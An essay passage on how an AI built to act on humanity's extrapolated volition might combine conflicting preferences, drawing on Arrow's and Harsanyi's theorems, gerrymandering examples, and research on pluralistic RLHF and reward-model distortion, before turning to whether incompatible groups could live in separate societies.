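Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else. For each of the other 99%, a good future is worth +1, an empty universe is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. If talks fail, the 99% have a 99% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of hell, so the expected value for each of them is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, and they would prefer an empty universe. Their delegates would therefore let the 1% use all the world's resources however they liked, in exchange for not creating hell.

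If hell is *h* times as bad as a good future is good, this happens whenever the share of people who want hell is greater than 1/(1 + *h*). When *h* is 100, the threshold is just under 1%. When *h* is a million, about 8,000 people in a population of eight billion would be enough. It can also happen with much smaller stakes. If five people negotiate over cake and spanking, four of them consider a spanking five times as bad as a cake is good, and the fifth is a sadist, then the expected value for each of the four without a deal is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2.

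A ban on threats would not solve this, because people who sincerely want a hell don't need to threaten anyone. The other delegates already know what these people would do with a winning vote. In the earlier example of extortion, by contrast, Alice threatened animals she didn't care about so that Bob would pay her.

Cederborg imagined fanatics who believe that heretics deserve torture, but who would accept a guaranteed lesser punishment instead of a small chance of the worst one possible. If the worst punishment has a value of −1,000,000 to the heretics and 1% of people are fanatics, the heretics' expected value without a deal is about −9,999. They would therefore agree to a guaranteed punishment with a value of −5,000, which is 50 times as bad as the hell in the simpler example. A cleverer AI would make this outcome worse, because it could invent a worse maximum punishment.

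In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital agreeing that the argument was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He also wrote that anyone who might miss such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try.

### What should happen if they don't agree?

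Instead of a random dictator, the fallback could be the world as it would have been without the AI. Fanatics would then have much less power, because today they can't create the hell they want. If life without the AI is worth 0.2 to everyone else, no delegate would accept an empty universe to avoid that life.

But this fallback also protects people who benefit from existing wrongs. A kidnapper would be worse off if the AI freed his captive, so a rule that the AI may leave nobody worse off would keep the captive locked up. And if everyone has a veto, two people could block every possible AI. One person might prefer no AI to one that failed to punish heretics, while the other might be a heretic who would rather have no AI than be punished.

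Alternatively, each person could receive an equal share of the universe and no power over anyone else's. The fanatics could not harm the heretics, but they could create new victims in their own 1%. If a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the total value would again be 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01 for people who care about those victims as much as about everyone else, though the selfish majority might not care about them.

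Cederborg prefers to remove some wishes before the bargaining starts. Under his rule, the AI would ignore any preference about a person whose volition it extrapolates, unless the preference reflected concern for that person's wellbeing or that person would approve of the AI considering it. This would filter out many of the preferences that economists call nosy, and the fanatics could no longer use the prospect of hell to extract concessions.

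Someone would still have to decide whom a preference is about, since an abolitionist's wish to free a slave also concerns the owner. The rule protects only people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, so it doesn't cover artificial victims who don't exist yet. Cederborg himself described this kind of safeguard as necessary but not sufficient.

He also claimed that any AI that does what a group wants will lack the safeguard, because billions of other people's votes will outweigh Steve's even on questions about Steve. This is a convincing argument against relying on votes alone. It applies less clearly to a group that adopts the safeguard as its own rule, though a group might not adopt or keep it.

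In comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a follow-up from January 2025, Cederborg argued that people can't leave the choice of procedure to an AI, because an AI that asks humanity how to settle disagreements will get different answers and need a procedure for settling those too. Another commenter thought that the first powerful AIs would probably just follow instructions, and could help people work out what to build next. Cederborg replied that such an assistant couldn't distinguish a bad procedure from a good one unless somebody had already told it what to look for.

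### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Some economists have tried to find out which procedures are possible at all. Kenneth Arrow considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce one ranking for society. He assumed a finite number of people and at least three options, and asked for the following:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever combination of rankings people have.
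- If everybody prefers one option to another, society does too.
- Society's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't usefully avoid this result, since each draw still produces a dictator.

A rule that scores each option by its place in people's rankings can fail. Suppose five people must build a city on the coast, in the mountains or in the desert, and each gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Three rank the coast first, the mountains second and the desert last. The other two rank the mountains first, the desert second and the coast last. The mountains win with 7 points, against 6 for the coast and 2 for the desert.

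If those two people come to dislike the desert and move it below the coast, the coast gets 8 points and wins. The winner changes even though nobody has changed their mind about the coast and the mountains. Economists call this points method the Borda count. AI developers can adopt it without meaning to, because simply pooling a whole population's preferences to train one model produces Borda scores, according to the paper *EGGROLL-IPO*.

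Extrapolation could avoid Arrow's result if, for example, people's volitions fit a pattern such as single-peaked preferences, which deliberation sometimes produces. But programmers who rely on this have to guess what people will want before the AI finds out.

An AI that understood people's minds could also measure how strongly they care, whereas Arrow's rules use only rankings. Sen proved that measuring strength helps only if it can be compared between people. The AI must know whether Ann cares more about animals than Ben does, not only that she cares twice as much about animals as about music. Yudkowsky's scores require such comparisons, but knowing every fact about Ann's and Ben's brains might not settle which scale to use.

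The AI could instead leave some options unranked. If it ranked one option above another only when everybody agreed, it would meet Arrow's other conditions without a dictator, but any one person could block a decision. Yudkowsky's idea of acting only where volitions cohere is a looser version of this. It avoids Arrow's theorem to the extent that the AI leaves disputed questions open, so it is least useful where one rule has to apply to everyone.

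### What Harsanyi's theorem requires

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a more positive result by considering choices under risk. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists his requirements. Each person, and society as a whole, must be able to compare any two options and rank them consistently. Adding the same chance of something else to two options must not change which is better. No outcome can be so good or bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If one option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, society must prefer it.

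Harsanyi proved that a society meeting these requirements must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, the numbers that describe how they choose between gambles. To see why, suppose Ann and Ben each hope for a present, and an outcome in which neither gets one scores 0. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get presents or neither does. In the second, it decides which of them gets a present. Ann and Ben each have a 50% chance of a present in both lotteries, so society must consider the lotteries equally good. The first is worth half the score for giving presents to both, and the second is worth half the score for Ann alone plus half the score for Ben alone. The score for both must therefore equal the sum of the separate scores.

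Someone who cares about equality might prefer the lottery in which both or neither get presents, because it never favours one person. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, warns that if the winner in the other lottery got a slightly better present, Ann and Ben would both prefer that lottery, but an AI that cared enough about equality would overrule them. An egalitarian could reply that they prefer it only because neither knows yet who will lose.

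Extrapolation might meet some of Harsanyi's requirements. It should remove many inconsistencies from people's preferences, and the AI could give everyone the same facts. Without the same facts, people might agree for incompatible reasons, as when two men both want a duel because each is 90% sure of winning. A reader of the LessWrong post doubted that shared facts would always lead people to the same probabilities, since they might start from different assumptions before seeing any evidence.

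Other requirements may fail even after ideal reflection. Someone who thinks damnation is infinitely worse than any earthly loss will not accept even a tiny chance of it, and that refusal needn't be a mistake in reasoning. Someone whose volition has a lot of spread may be unable to compare some options. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to such people by giving each person a set of utility functions and society a set of weighted sums. An AI could then act where all the sums agreed and leave other questions open, much as Yudkowsky wanted.

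Bargaining can also conflict with Harsanyi's requirements. Another reader imagined one agent who wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another who wants the same amount turned into staples. Without an AI, they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off can't choose paperclips or staples outright, but it could toss a coin. Yet under Harsanyi's requirements, a coin toss can never be better than both of its possible results. The two agents could instead toss the coin first and then build the AI that the winner wants. This would be fair to both beforehand, but the AI would serve only the winner.

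Sen and others objected that Harsanyi had only shown how to represent preferences, not that society should maximise wellbeing. In reply, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, started with a separate utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes and showed that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must follow a weighted version of that ranking. Another problem is that programmers would have to choose a rule before knowing what people's extrapolated volitions are. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for rules that cover many possible sets of preferences.

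None of this determines the weights. When critics of the LessWrong post worried about a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from resources than anyone else, the post's author suggested multiplying the monster's utility by a small number, but somebody would have to choose that number without guidance from the theorem.

An obvious way to add up people's preferences is to score each person's best possible outcome as 1 and their worst as 0, but this can let one person outweigh 99 others. Suppose 99 people out of 100 consider hell a million times as bad as a good future is good. On this scale, each of them loses only about a millionth of a point if a good future becomes an empty universe, or about 0.0001 together. If the remaining person is a fanatic who would gain 0.001 by taking all the resources for himself, the sum favours giving them to him. If the AI instead counted each person's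 loss of a good future as 1 point, the fanatic would have to gain more than 99 points to outweigh the others.

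## Should volitions be combined person by person or group by group?

Even after settling how much each person counts, programmers would have to decide whether the AI should combine volitions person by person or group by group. It could pool everyone's volitions at once, as Yudkowsky proposed. It could work out a volition for each group and then combine those. Or it could let groups live apart under their own rules and so avoid combining most of their wishes.

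### Nine people in three groups

Suppose nine people must choose between A and B. Four want A and five want B, so B wins if the AI counts each person's vote. The nine people live in three villages and work in three trades, with three people in each village and each trade. The table shows the result if each village, or each trade, decides by majority and then casts one vote.

| Division | Groups | Votes of the groups | Winner |
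|---|---|---|---|
| By village | AAB, AAB, BBB | A, A, B | A |
| By trade | AAA, ABB, BBB | A, B, B | B |

Nobody has changed their mind, but A wins by village because its four supporters are just enough to carry two villages, while B wins the remaining village with one more vote than it needs. Of the 280 ways to divide nine people into three groups of three, 60 make A the winner. The smaller side would therefore win about a fifth of the time under a random division, and somebody who could choose the division could guarantee that it won.

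In large populations, an even smaller minority can win. If 10,201 people form 101 groups of 101, then 51 supporters in each of 51 groups are enough to win, which is 2,601 people, or about a quarter of the population. American politicians have long drawn electoral districts with this in mind, which is called gerrymandering. The effect can also occur without anyone redrawing borders. In 2016 Donald Trump became president with almost 3 million fewer votes than Hillary Clinton, because nearly every state gives all its electors to whoever wins that state.

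Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. If they chose the groups, they could have far more influence than one vote each, even if they never voted.

A group stage doesn't have to distort the result. If each village reported how many of its members wanted A and how many wanted B, the AI could add up the figures, and B would win by five to four under either division. Adding up totals that include how strongly people care would also give the same result under either division. Grouping therefore changes the outcome only if the groups' reports leave something out or if the AI weights groups out of proportion to their size.

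Leaving out dissenters is especially misleading when an AI is looking for strong agreement. Suppose humanity consists of ten groups, and 60% of each group favours some rule. All ten groups would count as in favour, so the AI would find unanimity even though 40% of people object. The AI could exclude groups this divided because they have no sub-volition. But it would then have nothing to combine for men, women or most nations, and would have to go back to counting individuals.

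### No neutral way to divide people

The nine people could vote on whether to divide themselves by village or by trade. The four who want A would choose villages and the five who want B would choose trades. Villages would win two to one if this vote were counted by village, and trades would win two to one if it were counted by trade, so the result would depend on the division they started with. A simple count of the nine would just repeat the original five-to-four vote.

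People belong to many groups at once. A woman in Lagos may be a Nigerian, a Muslim, a doctor and a mother. If the AI counts her once in every group, people with many memberships will have more influence than people with few. If it counts her in only one, somebody has to choose which one.

The AI could instead form a separate group for every combination of memberships. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that *K* overlapping groups can produce up to 2^*K* combinations. With 33 groups there could be about 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive. Many people would then be alone in their group, and combining volitions group by group would be much the same as combining them person by person.

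Letting people choose their own group would be less arbitrary, but they could then change the result by choosing where to register, and extrapolated people, who know all the facts, would know how. Suppose two people from the village that unanimously wants B register elsewhere, one in each of the other villages. Both of those villages would then be tied, and B would win on the vote of the one person who stayed behind.

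### A minority that pooling hides

Pooling avoids having to choose groups, but it can overlook a minority whose preferences consistently differ from the majority's. This can happen when developers train a language model on many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A standard reward model has no information about who made each choice.

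Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model trained in this way ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the average share of comparisons an answer would win against the alternatives. An answer that would win 90% of comparisons with one alternative and 50% with another averages 70%. This gives the same order as the points method that put the mountains ahead of the coast, because each point represents a win over one alternative.

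They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from poor families. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and hurts poor students a lot.

Suppose that 100 users each gain 1 unit from essay tips, while 20 of them gain 20 units from information about the grant and the other 80 gain nothing from it. The tips would win 80% of comparisons, but the information would bring users an average of 4 units, compared with 1 for the tips.

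The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often. It explains how a reward model can fail a minority but doesn't measure how often this happens. Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that people may gain by misreporting their preferences, though this would matter less if an AI could examine their minds directly.

Their remedy does not require groups. Their model predicts the range of scores that different people might give each answer, rather than a single score. If everybody scores one answer 5, while half score another 0 and half score it 10, both answers average 5, but only the range shows the disagreement. When they tested the method on data that mixed two aims, being helpful and avoiding harm, it detected where the aims clashed without being told which aim lay behind each choice. An AI looking for coherence could likewise detect that people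 disagree before it knew who held which view.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) did use groups. It proved, for a simplified kind of reward model, that a single model must serve a distinctive group less well than a model of the group's own could. The minimum shortfall increases as the group becomes more unusual or makes up a smaller share of the population.

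One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with opposing preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

Their method sorts users into clusters by their choices and trains a reward model for each cluster. It then repeatedly finds the cluster that the language model serves worst and adjusts the model to serve that cluster better. In one test, judges (also GPT-4) preferred the adjusted model's answers to the original's in 57.5% of cases by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one mixture, the figures were 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority.

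These early results come from small models and simulated users whom the researchers had deliberately split into two groups. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing aims in this way makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

If an AI follows a rule that protects the worst-off group, its choice also depends on how the groups are drawn. Suppose a policy called Bold gives 900 people 10 units each and another 100 people 4 units each, while a policy called Even gives everybody 5. If those 900 and 100 are the two groups, the AI chooses Even, which gives 900 people 5 fewer units each so that 100 can each have 1 more. If the AI instead divides the same people by sex, and each sex contains the same mixture, Bold gives both groups an average of 9.4, so the AI chooses Bold.

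A further problem for CEV is that fanatics who want to torture heretics might be the least satisfied group in any future that most people could tolerate. A rule that always helped the least satisfied group would then keep making concessions to them.

A less extreme option is to require a minimum for each group. Brodkey and colleagues describe work by Latham and Moharrami (2026), who maximise the whole population's welfare subject to a specified minimum for protected groups. A minimum of 3 units per person would allow Bold under either division, but a minimum of 4.5 would rule it out when the 100 form their own group. Someone would still have to choose the groups and the minimum.

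### How far pooled methods can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked whether pooled methods at least serve people well on average. They measured a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could give users to the average benefit they get from the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average benefit they could have had.

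They assume that people usually, but not always, choose the answer they prefer, and a number β measures how reliably they do so. When β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time, but someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 chooses the first only 62% of the time.

Suppose 20% of people value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, even though X has an average value of 0.20 and each other answer averages 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can identify X as the best answer, however many people take part.

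Any method that collects one comparison per person can have a distortion as high as (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) never does worse than this. It chooses a random mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time.

RLHF's distortion can be at least twice as high for large β, and it can grow exponentially with β when developers keep the new model close to the original one, as they usually do. These are proofs about worst cases, not measurements of real chatbots. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) partly defends RLHF. According to Brodkey and colleagues, the paper shows that distortion grows only in proportion to β if developers cap extreme reward scores and people compare answers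 drawn from the original model.

None of this means an AI has to combine people by group. NLHF pools everyone too, and it gives the best guarantee possible with such limited information. The comparisons don't show how strongly people care. An AI that could measure and compare this would find that X was the best answer without dividing people into groups.

Pooling can also leave almost half the population without the answer they want. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups that want opposite answers, one with 50.1% of people and the other with 49.9%. Both RLHF and NLHF always give the larger group's answer, so the result would reverse if 0.2% of people changed sides.

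Kim and colleagues' method makes an answer more likely as more people rank it first, so it doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. It can't exactly match the share of people who rank each answer first, because comparisons between pairs of answers don't always reveal that share. Suppose half of a population ranks three options in the order A, B, C, and the other half C, B, A. Every pair of options ties. Every pair also ties in a second population where half the people rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though nobody in the first population puts B first and half the people in the second do. The method therefore guarantees each group only some fraction of its proportional share, and it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

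A chatbot that answers millions of questions can give each side's answer about half the time, but an AI that decides once whether anyone may own slaves can't do this. A lottery would leave the losers with nothing, and it would give people who want a hell a proportional chance of getting one.

### Different answers for different people

Grouping people is most useful when they don't all have to accept the same result. If half of people want only X and half want only Y, any single answer or random mixture gives them, on average, 50% of what they want. With information about who wants which, a system can give everyone all of what they want.

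Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm for this allows groups to overlap. It keeps a recommended mixture of answers for each group, and gives each person a weighted blend of the recommendations for all their groups. Whenever someone compares two answers, the algorithm updates the recommendations for all of that person's groups. Brodkey and colleagues proved that, with enough data, each group on the list gets at least the guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against the best single mixture for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, the group comes close to getting the best result it could.

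They tried this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The six groups were the whole sample and five subgroups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. On average, the worst-served group would have done 28% better with its own best mixture than with the one NLHF chose, but only 8% better than with the one the new algorithm chose. Serving everybody a random coffee left a gap of 12%, so the worst-served group would have been better off with no learning than with NLHF. A second test gave similar results, but all its ratings came from a language model.

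The guarantee covers only groups that somebody lists beforehand, so it would not protect a minority that nobody thought of. The researchers chose the coffee groups after looking at about a tenth of the data, partly to include some whose tastes differed from the average. Knowing which groups a person belongs to also helps only if it reveals something about what they want.

Taste in coffee is also an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anybody else's. If the nine people were choosing what to drink, four could have A and five could have B without a vote. People would have to live more separately to choose their marriage laws or religious rules this way.

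### Separate societies

In 2010 a commenter on LessWrong asked what people and their AIs should do if humanity turned out to have incompatible values and its tribes went their separate ways. The commenter doubted that conflicting wishes always have a shared goal behind them. For example, someone may want to marry her boyfriend and also want him to be happy. If he would be happier unmarried, she still has both wishes, and neither is just a means to the other. The commenter suggested that people might need an ethics that gives moral weight to the preferences of beings who don't share their values, but admitted they didn't have one.

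Most disagreement about values lies within each sex and within each country, so separating people by sex or nationality would leave most of it in place. If people instead sorted themselves by their opinion on a question, that would remove far more of the disagreement about that question, but they would still disagree about unrelated ones. Separation would therefore work better if individuals chose their own societies than if an AI assigned them by sex or nationality.

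Children can't make that choice. Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to after hearing it explained, but he called parents and children a dangerous exception that society recognises. Suppose a girl in a strict religious society would come to love its rules if she grew up there, but would reject them if she grew up anywhere else. The AI can't decide where she should live by asking what she would want as an adult, because the answer depends on where she grows up.

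Courts already face a version of this problem. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, who partly dissented, objected that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and thought the courts should ask the children. Robert Nozick raised the same difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which imagines many communities that people can freely join and leave. Children would need to know what other communities were like, but some communities would consider that knowledge harmful. A rule that every child must learn about the alternatives and may leave as an adult would be a reasonable compromise, though the strictest communities would see it as interference.

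Adults might also want to live with members of another group. If two people from different religious societies marry, one of them must move or they must find a society that accepts both. If men and women settled opposite sides of the galaxy, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, couples who wanted to stay together would need somewhere else to live. Mixed societies could take them in, but only if enough people from both groups wanted to join. People can also want to live among neighbours who don't want them, and then separation satisfies only the neighbours.

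The freedom to leave would change the societies that people left. Those with the most doubts would probably go first, and those who stayed might become more extreme from talking only to each other. They might then be less willing to let the next person go. Leaving is also hard for someone who would lose their family or who has never heard of anywhere else.

Somebody would have to protect people's right to leave and stop one society from invading another. A superintelligent AI could do this, but it would need rules that apply to every society. For example, it would have to decide how much of the universe each society gets, and whether any of them may create conscious beings and torture them. If a few societies would allow torture and the rest would forbid it everywhere, keeping them apart wouldn't satisfy both groups.

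If each society had one vote on these common rules, a society could triple its influence by splitting into three. Giving each society an equal share of territory would create the same incentive to split. Counting people instead of societies removes that incentive, but it means pooling volitions person by person again, at least for the common rules. Yudkowsky hoped such rules would be so few and simple that people could learn them all. An AI could then pool everyone's volitions to choose those rules, look for minorities that the pool might have overlooked, and leave people to form their own societies within the rules. Each society would still have to accept some rules that most of its members might have rejected.
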